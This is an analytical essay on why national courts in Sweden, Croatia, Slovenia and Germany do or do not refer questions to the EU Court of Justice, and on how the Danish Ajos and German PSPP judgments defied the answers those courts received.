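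The parties raised the issue of referral in 92% of the 728 cases, most often companies and private individuals who were challenging a public authority. Courts granted only 31 of the 673 party requests, a little under 5%. Judges raised the issue themselves in only 36 cases but referred in 25 of them, so 42% of all references began with a judge. At least one party opposed referral in 12 of those 36 cases, and the court still referred in 11 of the 12.

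These figures don't fit well with the view that the judiciary simply resists Luxembourg. A low success rate for parties is also weak evidence of wrongful refusals, because requesting a reference takes a litigant almost no effort. In 85 cases a party asked for a reference only in case its other arguments failed, and only one of these requests succeeded. Most requests went to lower courts, which had no duty to grant them unless they doubted the validity of an EU act.

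The duty to refer does seem to matter. Swedish courts of last instance granted 14% of party requests and made 39 of the 60 references, even though they had the least reason to refer under the simple line model, where judges care only about the outcome. In a statistical model that controlled for the type of court and the opposing party's attitude, the odds that a last-instance court would grant a request were almost eleven times those of other courts. Nilsson thinks the legal obligation probably explains part of this, citing Jaremba and Kappé's work on the highest Belgian courts in support.

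That comparison has a serious gap, however. The data contain almost no cases in which a supreme court refused leave to appeal, the practice the Commission complained about. A supreme court that avoided awkward questions by refusing leave and handled the rest correctly would look exemplary in these figures.

Referral rates also varied widely with the other party's attitude. When it supported the request or said it had no objection, courts referred in half the cases. When it objected, they referred in 9%, and when it said nothing, in about 1%. Judges may be sparing the parties a delay that one of them does not want. Or opponents may agree on a reference mainly when the question is truly open, in which case the judges are responding to the question rather than to the parties. Nilsson does not claim that the parties' attitudes cause the decision.

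In the companion study, Nilsson examined the 668 cases in which courts declined to refer and sorted the reasons they gave. Twelve decisions were too obscure to classify, and some of the others gave more than one reason.

| Reason for not referring | Courts of last instance (156 reasons) | Other courts (557 reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| EU law irrelevant or reference unnecessary | 40% | 25% |
| Acte éclairé | 31% | 9% |
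| Acte clair | 11% | 8% |
| EU act valid | 0% | 0.4% |
| Other, including no real reason | 18% | 58% |

Swedish courts of last instance seldom used acte clair, although lawyers have worried about it since 1982, and they relied on it alone in only nine cases. When they did use it, they explained little, and a court made clear in only two cases that it had compared language versions of the text. Irrelevance was a far more common reason for not referring. It is also hard to check, because an outsider has to work through the national law to see whether the court could really have decided the case without EU law. If these courts do withhold questions strategically, irrelevance and refusals of leave would conceal this better than acte clair.

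The most frequent reason lower courts gave was a bare statement that they found "no reason to refer", or something equivalent. This occurred in 195 instances, although other parts of the judgment sometimes explained the decision. In another 43, they cited a national source, typically a supreme court that had itself chosen not to refer. Lower courts seem to be deferring to the courts above them here. A single confident refusal by a supreme court can stop lower courts from referring for years, whatever the motive for it.

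### What judges report

Interviews can reveal motives that judges leave out of their judgments. For *Why passive?*, Leijon and Glavina (2022) interviewed judges in Croatia, Slovenia and Sweden about why they did not refer. Judges in all three countries said that the formal rules did not require a reference, that a reference would have burdened the parties, and that it might have damaged their own reputations. Swedish judges added that they wanted to spare the Court of Justice unnecessary work. Croatian and Slovenian judges mentioned a fear of sanctions and a lack of knowledge and resources.

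A judge who fears looking foolish before the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has a personal reason not to refer a question. This differs from strategic avoidance because the judge may not care who wins. Interviews are poorly suited to finding judges who do care. Someone who withheld a question to protect a favoured reading of the law is unlikely to tell a researcher, and may no longer remember that as the reason.

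Glavina compared such explanations by inviting all first- and second-instance judges in Slovenia and Croatia to answer a survey in spring 2017. About one in six replied, 415 in total. She asked how likely they were to send a question to the EU Court of Justice if they had doubts about the meaning of EU law, and related their answers to their knowledge, attitudes and working conditions.

Knowledge of the procedure had one of the strongest effects. For each extra point on a five-point scale, the odds that a judge would report a higher likelihood of referring almost tripled. The odds were about 53% lower for judges whose court had no adviser or research unit for EU law than for those who had such help. They were 56% lower for first-instance judges than for appeal judges. In separate interviews, some first-instance judges had told Glavina that EU questions were for the courts above them.

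Workload had a less simple effect. Judges who decided more than 450 cases a year were the least willing to refer, but those with fewer than about 130 were also less willing than the judges in between. Glavina suggests that judges with few cases seldom meet EU law and do not learn how to handle it. The busiest judges are under official pressure, because Slovenia and Croatia set targets for how many cases judges close or how quickly they close them. A judge who misses a target can receive a lower grade and eventually lose salary or even the post. A judge whose reference will overrun a time limit must write a special report justifying the delay.

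These targets have the same effect as the keeper's private benefit a, even on a judge who has no view about the outcome. An observer who saw only that the judge made no reference could easily mistake this for an attempt to protect national law.

Attitudes towards the EU also mattered. The more strongly judges saw themselves as EU law judges, the more willing they were to refer, with odds about 1.5 times higher for each step on the scale. Glavina reads this as support for the view that judges' ideology shapes their use of the procedure. The finding fits strategic avoidance, because judges who are sceptical of integration would want to avoid involving the Court of Justice. But judges who have studied EU law and apply it every week are also likely to see themselves as EU law judges, and Glavina's controls for knowledge and experience rely on the judges' own estimates.

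The survey measured what judges said they would do, and only four of the 415 had ever referred a question. The main model used complete answers from just 145 judges, and judges interested in EU law may have been more inclined to reply. Glavina adjusted for similarities among judges within the same country, but this adjustment is unreliable with only two countries, so the exact significance levels deserve little weight. The results still suggest that judges may decline to refer questions for no strategic reason, but because they lack an EU law adviser or do not know the procedure well.

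### Low referral rates in Germany

National totals can mislead as a measure of courts' reluctance to refer. German courts make more references in total than those of any other member state, which has earned them a reputation for cooperation that Spieker disputes. In 2023 they sent 94 of the 518 references that reached Luxembourg, about 18%, which only matches Germany's share of the EU population. From 2009 to 2023, Germany ranked 15th among member states in references per inhabitant, 12th in references per incoming civil and administrative case, and 20th in references per judge.

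Spieker considers the same possible causes as Glavina. In a 2011 study for the European Parliament, 65% of the German judges and prosecutors who replied said they had little or no knowledge of how to refer a case. The figure was 44% in Austria, 40% in Luxembourg, 30% in Bulgaria and 13% in Ireland, all of which refer more cases relative to their size. Practice may partly explain the difference, because judges who refer cases learn how to do it. Germany's workload does not seem unusual, since its judges receive no more cases each than judges elsewhere.

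Distrust of the Court of Justice comes closer to a strategic motive for not referring. Spieker cites a study by Juan Mayoral in which 68.61% of German judges expressed trust in the Court, a clear majority but the lowest share among the judiciaries compared. He suspects that decades of criticism from the Federal Constitutional Court have influenced other judges' trust. But distrust can also be an honest reason to refer less, as the earlier calculation showed.

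The rankings may be misleading. France, Italy, Spain and Poland also refer less than average for their size, and the leading countries are mostly small. Spieker rejects the idea that large countries run short of new questions, because human dealings are endlessly varied and EU law keeps changing. But the idea is stronger than he allows, because a ruling from Luxembourg settles a point for every court in the Union. A thousand judges with the same doubt need only one reference between them, so the number of references a country needs should grow more slowly than its number of judges. A low rate per judge could mean that German judges hold questions back or that another judge has already asked them.

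Sweden's reputation for reluctance has the same weakness, because it rests largely on comparisons of totals. Nilsson notes that the legal scholars Morten Broberg and Niels Fenger found that Sweden makes about as many references as one would expect from its population, litigation habits and length of membership. Bernitz (2010) found no Swedish case in which judges had openly shown reluctance to accept that EU law prevails over national law, but added that a lack of references might sometimes indicate "a certain silent resistance". He may be right, but when a court makes no reference, there is nothing in the record to prove that it was resisting.

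### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a court of last instance rejects the trainee's claim and adds that it sees no reason to refer. Its judges might want to keep a narrow reading of "worker". Or they might have forty judgments due by the end of the month, or not know that courts in other countries read the word more broadly. Perhaps nobody on that court has ever referred a labour case. The judgment could be identical whatever the reason, because the legal test is only whether an exception applied.

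The explanations do make different predictions about what would lead the court to refer more often:

| Explanation | The court should refer more when |
|---|---|
| Strategy | it expects an answer it likes |
| Workload | it has fewer cases or more staff |
| Hierarchy | no higher court can take over the question |
| Ignorance | somebody explains the procedure or points out the doubt |
| Habit | respected colleagues start to refer |

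A good test of strategy would take equally difficult questions from one court and compare those on which the judges could expect Luxembourg to agree with them and those on which they could expect it to disagree. An overworked court should fail to refer both kinds equally often, while a strategic court should mainly avoid referring the second. Researchers would need a measure of difficulty independent of the court's own account, such as conflicting foreign judgments or a dissent. In one of Nilsson's cases, both parties and a minority of the judges wanted a reference, but the majority declined. The majority knew that the question was open to debate, though they may have sincerely believed that their colleagues were wrong.

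The direction of a court's mistakes is another clue to whether it declined to refer for strategic reasons. When another court later refers the same question, the ruling shows whether the first court read the law correctly. One mistake is weak evidence, as the earlier discussion of the French Conseil d'État showed. Over many cases, however, careless errors should fall on both sides, while strategic errors should favour the court's preferred policy. This test is not enough by itself, because habit can also push errors steadily in one direction. In the Norwegian convictions, all of the mistakes went against people on benefits because everyone had started from the same national rule and nobody had looked beyond it.

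It therefore helps to see what a court does after learning of its mistake, because new information will correct a court that was ignorant but not one that already knew and preferred its own answer. Norway's Supreme Court asked the EFTA Court within about a year of the public admission and then acquitted. The Federal Fiscal Court had the Court of Justice's view in 1977, 1982 and 1984, the last time in the very case before it, and still declined to refer. On this evidence, *Kloppenburg* is a strong case of strategic avoidance and the Norwegian convictions are a weak one. *Ng Ka Ling* lies between them, because the Court of Final Appeal plainly wanted to keep such decisions in Hong Kong but had a defensible reading of Article 158 that allowed it to.

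None of the studies described above compared wanted with unwanted answers in this way, so they cannot show what percentage of silence is strategic. They offer better evidence for ordinary causes, particularly knowledge, court level and the legal duty, partly because those are easier to measure. Refusals of leave to appeal would be a good place to look for strategic silence, since supreme courts have the most freedom there and explain the least. Nilsson estimates that studying Sweden alone would mean reading thousands of these decisions by hand, and in most of them the court states only that it has found no reason to grant leave.

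## Asking and then rejecting the answer: Ajos and PSPP

The Danish Supreme Court and the German Federal Constitutional Court each referred questions and then defied the answers. Those answers are on record, whereas nobody can be sure what answer a withheld question would have received. The Danish case, *Ajos*, was about three months' pay for one employee, and the German case, *PSPP*, was about bond purchases worth more than two trillion euros.

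### A severance payment in Denmark

Karsten Eigil Rasmussen started work for Ajos, a private Danish company, in June 1984. Ajos dismissed him in May 2009, when he was 60, and he soon took a job with another company. Danish law gave salaried employees a severance allowance of one, two or three months' salary after 12, 15 or 18 years of service, so Rasmussen would normally have received three months' pay.

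Under an exception in Section 2a(3) of the Law on salaried employees, an employer owed nothing if the employee would receive an old-age pension from the employer on leaving and had joined the pension scheme before the age of 50. Danish courts consistently applied this exception to anyone entitled to such a pension, according to *Dansk Industri (DI)* (2016), the judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union later answered the Danish questions. The exception therefore covered Rasmussen, although he kept working and did not draw his pension.

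The Court of Justice had already examined the exception in *Ingeniørforeningen i Danmark*, usually called *Andersen*. A regional authority had dismissed Ole Andersen at 63 after 27 years of service. He registered as a jobseeker, but the authority refused him the allowance because he could have retired. On 12 October 2010 the Court held that the exception breached Directive 2000/78, which prohibits age discrimination at work. *Mutual Disempowerment* (Šadl and Mair, 2017) explains that the Court accepted Denmark's aims as legitimate but found the exception unnecessary, since it penalised people who wanted to continue their careers.

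Andersen could rely on the directive because his employer was a public body. A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private employer, so the Danish Supreme Court continued to apply the exception in the private sector.

But there was another way to challenge the exception. In *Mangold* (2005) and *Kücükdeveci* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the ban on age discrimination was also a general principle of EU law, an unwritten rule that the Court derived from international treaties and the constitutional traditions of the member states. National courts had to apply it even in disputes between private parties. Critics accused the Court of inventing law and exceeding its powers, and some of its own advocates general had doubts.

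Rasmussen's trade union sued Ajos in March 2012. He died during the case, and his heirs continued it. In January 2014 the Maritime and Commercial Court awarded them the allowance, relying on *Andersen* and the general principle. Ajos appealed to the Supreme Court.

### The questions from Copenhagen

The Supreme Court referred two questions in September 2014, although neither party had asked for a reference (Krunke and Klinge 2018, *The Danish Ajos Case*). The first was whether the general principle ruled out the Danish exception. The second was whether a Danish court could weigh that principle against legal certainty and the protection of legitimate expectations, which allow people to rely on the law as it stands, and if so, whether it could let the employer keep the money. The Supreme Court also asked whether it mattered that the employee might be able to claim compensation from the Danish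 state.

Krunke and Klinge call the framing "somewhat rhetorical" because the second question already contained the solution that the Supreme Court wanted. The Danish government wanted the same solution, and told the Court of Justice that legal certainty should weigh more heavily than the age principle and that the national court should do the final balancing. The Supreme Court was therefore not seeking support against its own government, as the Polish Supreme Court was in 2018.

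EU law requires national courts to interpret national law consistently with a directive as far as possible, but not *contra legem*, meaning in a way that contradicts the national statute. The Supreme Court's reference also rested on the premise, which others disputed, that a consistent interpretation of section 2a(3) would be *contra legem*.

Advocate General Bot disagreed in November 2015. He thought the wording was ambiguous, so the Supreme Court would only have to change its own case law. According to Šadl and Mair, he also doubted whether the court had made the reference for the right reasons. In *Andersen*, Advocate General Kokott had reported that the Danish government did not seem to think a consistent reading impossible. In English translation, the exception applied to an employee who "will receive" a pension. Read literally, it might not cover Rasmussen, who had left his pension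 untouched.

### The answer of April 2016

The Court of Justice gave its answer on 19 April 2016. It held that the general principle gave at least as much protection as the directive, so the exception that had failed in *Andersen* failed here as well. It then left the Supreme Court two options:

- **Consistent interpretation.** The Supreme Court could read section 2a(3) in line with the directive. It could not call this impossible merely because it had always read the provision differently, since the duty of consistent interpretation includes changing settled case law where necessary.
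- **Disapplying the statute.** If a consistent reading really was impossible, the Supreme Court had to set section 2a(3) aside in this case and decide as if the exception did not exist.

Advocate General Bot suggested that the Court of Justice itself test the Danish premise that the statute could not be interpreted consistently with EU law. The Court instead left that question to the Danish Supreme Court.

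The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the proposed balancing. A ruling on what EU law means also covers events before the ruling, unless the Court limits it in exceptional circumstances. If Ajos could defeat the claim by relying on its legitimate expectations, a national court would in effect be limiting the ruling in time, and the person who had brought the case would gain nothing from winning the argument. The Court added that a possible claim against the state did not change the national court's duty.

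### The judgment of December 2016

On 6 December 2016, the Supreme Court took neither option and found for Ajos. Its reasoning has two parts, and the judges disagreed only on the second.

All nine judges agreed that a consistent reading was impossible. They relied on the legislative history as well as their earlier decisions, which the Court of Justice had said would not be enough on their own. Parliament had introduced the rule in 1971 and kept its wording when it amended the law in 1996. The heirs argued that the Anti-Discrimination Act, amended in 2004 to implement the directive, should prevail as the later and more specific statute. But the preparatory documents for that amendment showed that the legislature thought section 2a could stay as it was. The judges concluded that the Danish position was clear and that no method of interpretation recognised in Danish law could change it.

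Eight of the nine judges rejected the remaining option, which was to disapply the exception. They accepted that the Court of Justice decides whether a rule of EU law has direct effect and takes precedence over national law, including between individuals. But in their view, whether the rule could have that effect *in Denmark* depended on the Law on accession, the statute by which Denmark joined the European Community and transferred powers to it.

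The majority found nothing in that law, its later amendments or their preparatory documents that allowed an unwritten principle to override a statute in a private dispute. The principle had no basis in a specific treaty article, and the documents for the 2008 amendment, which prepared for the Lisbon Treaty, did not mention *Mangold*, although it had been decided several years earlier. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly prohibits age discrimination, but it became binding only in December 2009, after Rasmussen had left Ajos. The judges added that the Charter would not have had direct effect in Denmark anyway.

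The majority then said that they would exceed their powers as judges if they disapplied section 2a(3) without a basis in the Law on accession. Ajos could therefore rely on the exception. The Danish Supreme Court's *The relationship between EU law and Danish law* (2016) summarises this result in a few paragraphs. By Šadl and Mair's count, the full judgment devotes about 20 of its 70 pages to listing legal sources, with long quotations from parliamentary papers and ministry reports.

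The dissenting judge used the Supreme Court's own precedents against it. In its 1998 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, the Supreme Court had said that Danish courts could refuse to apply an EU act that the Court of Justice had upheld only in an extraordinary situation and if they were sufficiently certain that the act lay outside the powers Denmark had transferred. The same applied to rules and principles based on the Court of Justice's case law.

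She saw no such situation here. Denmark had joined in 1973 knowing that the Court of Justice developed the law beyond the wording of the treaties. In 1964 the Court had established primacy, the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, though no treaty article mentioned it. In 1976 it held that the treaty's rule on equal pay for men and women could impose duties on individuals. By transferring powers to this Court and later approving further treaties, the Danish parliament had accepted the Court's way of working.

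This is a strong objection, because the majority looked for a specific permission to apply the principle, while the 1998 test looked for a clear excess of power. A principle can easily fail the majority's test and pass the older one. Krunke and Klinge note that the Supreme Court may have departed from its own settled approach and so harmed the legal certainty it wanted to protect. They also offer a reading that favours the majority. The Supreme Court had warned in its 2013 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty that the Court of Justice must not widen the Union's powers through interpretation, and *Ajos* could be the first case in which it acted on that warning.

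### How far Ajos was defiance

Mikael Rask Madsen, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Urška Šadl predicted in *Legal Disintegration?* (Verfassungsblog, 2017) that people would remember *Ajos* as defiance of clear guidelines. Clasen's *Dansk Industri revisited* (2017) likewise describes the Danish court as overriding the Court of Justice.

That description fits the Supreme Court's refusal to reinterpret the statute less well than it fits the other half of the judgment. The legal scholar Sim Haket has partly defended the refusal, and there is a good case for doing so. Under EU law, national courts use the methods of interpretation that their own legal system recognises, and Danish courts give great weight to a statute's wording and parliamentary history. The Court of Justice had left the Danish courts to judge whether a consistent reading was possible, so the Supreme Court was making a decision that the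 ruling allowed it to make when it held that one was not.

Their answer may still have been wrong. Krunke and Klinge cite Ruth Nielsen and Christina Tvarnø, who think, as Bot did, that the Supreme Court could have read the statute consistently with EU law without contradicting the statute. But if the court misjudged how far Danish law allows judges to interpret a statute, its mistake was about Danish law, on which it has the last word.

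The refusal to disapply the exception has no such defence under the ruling. The Court of Justice had foreseen that a consistent reading might be impossible and had said that the national court must then disapply the exception. Krunke and Klinge consider the argument that the Supreme Court complied after all, because EU law does not require decisions *contra legem*. This argument confuses consistent interpretation with disapplication. The *contra legem* limit applies to how a court interprets a statute, while disapplication is for statutes that a court cannot interpret consistently with EU law. If the limit also covered disapplication, disapplication would never be available in the cases it was meant for.

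In *Ajos*, the Danish Supreme Court defied the Court of Justice only by holding that its reading of EU law had no force in Denmark in a case like this one. It did not claim that the reading was wrong. Denying the reading's force is in some ways the larger claim, because each member state has its own accession law. If each supreme court could decide from that law which EU principles apply in its country, EU law would differ from country to country.

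The motive is harder to establish. Madsen and his colleagues suggest that the political climate after the refugee crisis and the Brexit vote favoured a show of sovereignty, that the Supreme Court had been taking a harder line on the EU for years, and that Danish lawyers had become irritated with international courts that interpret texts broadly. These explanations are plausible, but none comes from the judges themselves.

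Šadl and Mair place more of the blame on the Court of Justice. It repeated its case law without engaging with the doubts that had led to the reference. It also asked the highest Danish court to abandon a reading that the court had presumably thought correct, which would have been "awkward if not humiliating". Their account helps explain the Danish reaction but does less to justify it, because the Court of Justice did answer the question about legal certainty and gave reasons, though brief ones.

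### What happened to the rule and to similar claimants

The Danish parliament had already amended section 2a to comply with EU law from 1 February 2015, more than a year before the Court of Justice answered. The Danish Supreme Court's judgment of December 2016 therefore mattered mainly for private-sector employees dismissed under the old rule. The amendment may also explain why the European Commission did not act. Writing in 2018, Krunke and Klinge had seen no sign of an infringement procedure, in which the Commission accuses a member state of breaking EU law.

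Rasmussen's heirs lost a payment that the first court had awarded them. The obvious alternative was to sue the state for failing to implement the directive properly, the remedy the Supreme Court had mentioned in its reference, but this proved a poor substitute for people in a similar position.

One obstacle to compensation was the limitation period. The Danish Supreme Court (2020) summarises a May 2019 judgment in which the holder of a deceased employee's estate claimed compensation from the Ministry of Employment over the same exception. The court applied the general three-year limitation period and found the claim too late.

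Another obstacle was that state liability requires a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. In a separate case, Denmark's Eastern High Court held that the state had not committed such a breach by leaving section 2a unamended before the *Andersen* ruling. Ajos dismissed Rasmussen more than a year before that ruling, so on the High Court's reasoning, a claim against the state over his dismissal would probably have failed even if it had been brought in time.

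Extra compensation from employers was also hard to get. In a group of disputes that followed *Andersen*, the Danish Supreme Court (2020) found the infringement too minor to justify compensation under the Anti-Discrimination Act. One of those employers had agreed to pay the allowance, but late. These outcomes support the Court of Justice's refusal to release the employer because the employee might have a claim against the state. The right against Ajos was worth three months' salary, and replacing it with a claim against the state would have added two conditions that a claimant could easily fail to meet.

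### Bond purchases and the German reference

The German dispute began with the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), which the European Central Bank (ECB) launched in March 2015. Under the programme, the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area bought government bonds and similar securities on the markets to increase the money supply, encourage spending and bring inflation back up to just below 2%. By November 2019 they had bought about €2.09 trillion worth.

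Several groups of Germans brought constitutional complaints. They argued that the programme financed governments, which Article 123 TFEU forbids the central banks to do, and that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy. The member states have given the Union power over monetary policy in the euro area but have kept most economic policy for themselves.

On 18 July 2017, the Federal Constitutional Court referred the PSPP case to the Court of Justice. This was only its second reference, after one about an earlier bond programme. The questions concerned the ban on monetary financing, the ECB's mandate and the member states' control over their budgets, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its final judgment, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020).

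The Court of Justice answered in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018 that the programme neither breached the ban nor exceeded the mandate. It accepted that bond purchases affect government borrowing and commercial banks, but treated such effects as part of how monetary policy works. Because the ECB has to make difficult technical forecasts, the Court of Justice asked only whether the ECB had made a manifest error or gone manifestly beyond what was necessary. It declined to answer a question about how losses might fall on national budgets because it considered the question hypothetical.

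### The judgment of 5 May 2020

After a two-day hearing in July 2019, the Federal Constitutional Court gave judgment on 5 May 2020. By seven votes to one, it declared acts of EU institutions *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. The court had long claimed the right to review EU acts on this ground but had never before used it to reject one.

The German court started from a fairly generous rule. It must accept the rulings of the Court of Justice even when there are weighty arguments against them, unless a ruling is objectively arbitrary or manifestly disregards the recognised methods of interpretation.

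The judges held that *Weiss* had crossed this line in its treatment of proportionality, the principle that a measure must not go further than its aim requires or do harm out of proportion to its benefits. In their view, the principle protects the division of powers. Almost any large monetary measure affects the economy, so an institution with power only over monetary policy must weigh those effects against the measure's aim. If nobody checks that it has, it can expand into economic policy by calling its measures monetary.

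The court listed effects that the ECB should have weighed. The programme made borrowing cheaper for governments, moved risky bonds off commercial banks' books, reduced the return on savings and helped unviable companies to survive. It also affected tenants, shareholders and property owners. The judges said that *Weiss* had left all of this out and had applied a test so mild that the ECB could in effect set the limits of its own mandate. They called the review "not comprehensible" and held that the Court of Justice had acted *ultra vires* in this part of its ruling. The ruling therefore did not bind them, and they examined the ECB's decisions themselves.

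The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that the ECB's decisions on the PSPP exceeded the bank's powers because they did not show that it had balanced the programme's benefits for monetary policy against its economic effects. Without that assessment, the court could not decide whether the programme was disproportionate in substance.

The court ruled that after no more than three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, could no longer take part in the purchases unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing comprehensibly that the effects were not disproportionate. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have to plan the sale of the bonds it already held. The judges ordered the federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to press for the assessment, and found that both had violated the complainants' rights by doing nothing.

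### How the dispute ended

Three days later the Court of Justice issued a press release insisting that it alone could rule that an act of an EU institution was contrary to EU law. The ECB agreed that only the Court of Justice could review its conduct, so it was reluctant to justify itself directly to a German court. But without some explanation, the Bundesbank, the ECB's largest shareholder, might have had to leave the programme in August.

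Both sides found an indirect way out. The Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases at its meeting in early June 2020 and published an account later that month. It also allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag declared by a large majority that the ECB had met the requirements, and the Bundesbank continued to buy bonds.

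Some of the complainants considered this inadequate and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment. The court rejected their applications in April 2021. The government and parliament had acted on the judgment, and the court would not replace their assessment of the ECB's documents with its own.

On 9 June 2021, the European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Germany for breaching the primacy of EU law and disregarding the authority of the Court of Justice. The Commission closed the case on 2 December 2021, before it reached the Court, in return for three commitments. Germany affirmed the primacy and uniform application of EU law, recognised that the Court's rulings are final and binding and that only the Court can review the legality of EU acts, and its government promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another *ultra vires* finding.

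The last promise is weaker than it sounds, because a German government cannot tell the Federal Constitutional Court how to decide. The judgment of May 2020 and the doctrine behind it still stand. The settlement kept the programme running but did not resolve the disagreement between the two courts.

### Did the German court ask in good faith?

Critics charge that the Federal Constitutional Court's reference was a formality. They argue that the court asked mostly about monetary financing and the size of the programme, then condemned the ECB for failing to document a balancing exercise. If the questions hardly match the grounds for its ruling, the court may never have intended to let the answer decide the case.

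A comparison of the questions with the outcome gives this charge only limited support.

| Topic referred in 2017 | Court of Justice, 2018 | Federal Constitutional Court, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on monetary financing | No breach | Has considerable concerns but accepts the answer |
| ECB's mandate, including proportionality | Within the mandate | Rejects the answer |
| National budgets | Declines to answer the question on losses | Finds no violation |

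The reference included the decisive issue. One question on the mandate was whether the programme breached the principle of proportionality because of its strong economic effects. Another was whether the lack of specific reasons made it impossible to check that the programme was still necessary and proportionate. Both questions are close to the grounds for the eventual decision.

Part of the mismatch was also unavoidable. In 2020 the German judges objected to the method the Court of Justice had used in *Weiss*, which they could not have asked about before the Court applied it.

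In its PSPP judgment, the German court said it must accept an answer it disagrees with, as long as the Court of Justice uses recognised methods. It did so on monetary financing. The judges thought the Court of Justice had not examined the ECB's safeguards closely enough in *Weiss*, but they treated that part of the ruling as binding. This counts against doubts about the German court's willingness to listen, because a court that had decided from the start to ignore the answer could have rejected that part too.

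There is still reason to suspect that the Federal Constitutional Court had a closed mind. Whether a ruling is "comprehensible" depends heavily on the reader, much as acte clair depends on what seems obvious to the court applying it. The Court of Justice had explained why it applied a mild test, and a reader can find that explanation unpersuasive without finding it incomprehensible. The Federal Constitutional Court also had more than a year between *Weiss* and its own judgment to refer again, set out what it found missing and ask the Court of Justice to weigh the economic effects. Its failure to do so is better evidence of a closed mind than the wording of its first questions.

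The same comparison is more damaging to the Danish Supreme Court. In 2014 it asked about balancing the principle against age discrimination with legal certainty. In 2016 it based its decision on the Law on accession, which it had mentioned in neither question. The Court of Justice has no authority to interpret a Danish statute, but the Supreme Court could have warned that Danish law might not allow it to apply an unwritten principle. Krunke and Klinge note that the Supreme Court could have raised Denmark's constitutional identity, which the EU treaties oblige the Union to respect. The Danish government raised this, but the Supreme Court never did.

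### What the courts gained and lost by asking

The line example from earlier shows when it makes sense for a court to ask for an answer it is prepared to reject. Suppose a court of last instance at 0.3 loses 0.4 if it breaks its duty to refer, and 0.6 if it refers and then defies the ruling. The Court of Justice will either move to 0.3 or stay at 1. If it stays at 1, the national court would lose 0.7 by complying, so it defies the ruling. If r is the chance that the Court of Justice moves to 0.3, the expected loss from asking is (1 − r) × 0.6, which is below 0.4 only if r is more than one third.

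On these invented numbers, a court with little hope of persuading the Court of Justice does better to decide without asking, as the German Federal Fiscal Court did in *Kloppenburg*. A court with some hope does better to ask first and defy the answer only if it is unfavourable. The Danish judges in *Ajos* had some grounds for hope because several advocates general had criticised the case law on general principles, and the German judges in *PSPP* could point to a programme that had grown enormously since 2015.

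The calculation leaves out another reason for asking. Both courts had already made a reference a condition of refusal. In its 1998 judgment, the Danish court held that Danish courts cannot treat an EU act as inapplicable until the Court of Justice has ruled on its compatibility with the treaty. The German court set itself a similar condition in 2010. A court that wanted to refuse openly therefore had to make a reference first, so asking is weak evidence that it was willing to comply.

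Asking did have other benefits. Governments and the Commission could comment, the Court of Justice could defend or change its position, and everyone could later compare its answer with the national court's judgment. If the Danish Supreme Court had quietly found a reason not to refer Rasmussen's case, it would have attracted far less criticism and might have reached the same result.

Before April 2016, the Danish court could have said that nobody knew how legal certainty and the age principle fitted together. Once it had the answer, it could uphold the exception only by rejecting that answer. But it gained standing at home as a court willing to set limits to EU law, which Krunke and Klinge describe as a new identity for a traditionally cautious institution. The reference also kept the heirs waiting for more than two years, and they ended up worse off than after the first judgment.

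The German court gained more in practice. The ECB published reasons it might otherwise have kept private, and the German parliament examined them. But the court had to accept an assessment made through channels the ECB chose, and its judgment led to a formal accusation against Germany. The Court of Justice kept its legal position in both disputes, though two national courts had shown other courts how to depart from its answers. Šadl and Mair argue that the *Ajos* conflict weakened both courts as protectors of individual rights.

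In an Italian case from the same period, a second reference led the Court of Justice to qualify its earlier ruling. In *Taricco* (2015), the Court had required Italian courts to disapply time limits for prosecuting serious tax fraud. The Italian Constitutional Court thought this might violate the principle that criminal liability must be clearly laid down in law beforehand, so it made a second reference explaining the problem. In December 2017, the Court of Justice accepted that courts need not disapply the limits if doing so would breach that principle.

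The Danish Supreme Court might not have done as well with a second reference. Its case concerned employment law, which protects people less against changes in the rules than criminal law does, and the Court of Justice had already rejected its argument about legal certainty. But a second reference could have put the accession problem openly to the Court of Justice before Rasmussen's heirs had to bear the consequences.

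## Whether an interpreter may ever refuse a binding answer

The Danish and German courts each defied the Court of Justice on limited grounds. The German court relied on ultra vires review, its claimed power to reject EU acts that exceed the Union's powers, and the Danish court relied on Denmark's accession law. Some constitutional courts also claim a power of identity review, which protects the core of the national constitution even when the EU acts within its powers. In December 2025, in a case about Poland, the Court of Justice held that national courts have neither power.

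### The case for a national check

The EU has only the powers that its member states conferred on it in treaties approved by their parliaments, and the states keep the rest. If the Court of Justice alone decides how far those powers reach, it can enlarge them by mistake and nobody outside the EU can correct it. A national court that intervenes can say it is holding the EU to what parliament accepted.

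Governments have few ways to correct such a mistake. They can change the treaties only unanimously, so one government that likes a reading of a treaty can stop the other 26 from reversing it. They appoint the judges in Luxembourg for renewable six-year terms but cannot remove one over a judgment. A national court may be the only body that can act in time to help the person affected.

A post on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) goes further and treats ultra vires review as part of EU law. It relies on Article 5(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which limits the Union to the powers the member states have conferred on it, and Article 4(2), which obliges the Union to respect their national identities. On this view, a constitutional court that enforces those limits is upholding the treaties.

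These arguments are good reasons for some check on the Court of Justice, but weaker reasons for having national courts provide it. A national court that reviews the limits of EU power is also judging the limits of its own power, and the German constitution does not expressly let the Federal Constitutional Court invalidate EU acts. That court tried to address this problem in *Honeywell* (2010) by promising to act only against a manifest breach that significantly shifted the balance of powers against the member states, but it decides for itself whether a breach meets that test. Critics of *PSPP* doubted that a missing explanation, which the ECB could supply within three months, amounted to such a shift.

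### What threats of refusal have achieved

Defenders of refusal can also cite several occasions when the Court of Justice did more to protect rights or limit EU action after a national court had threatened not to follow it.

The best-known example began with a German grain trader that had forfeited a deposit on an export licence. In 1970 the Court of Justice declined to test the European rules against German constitutional rights, but said that it protected fundamental rights as general principles of its own law. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless held in *Solange I* (May 1974) that German courts could test European law against German basic rights for as long as (*solange*) the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. It then found that the deposit rules did not breach those basic rights.

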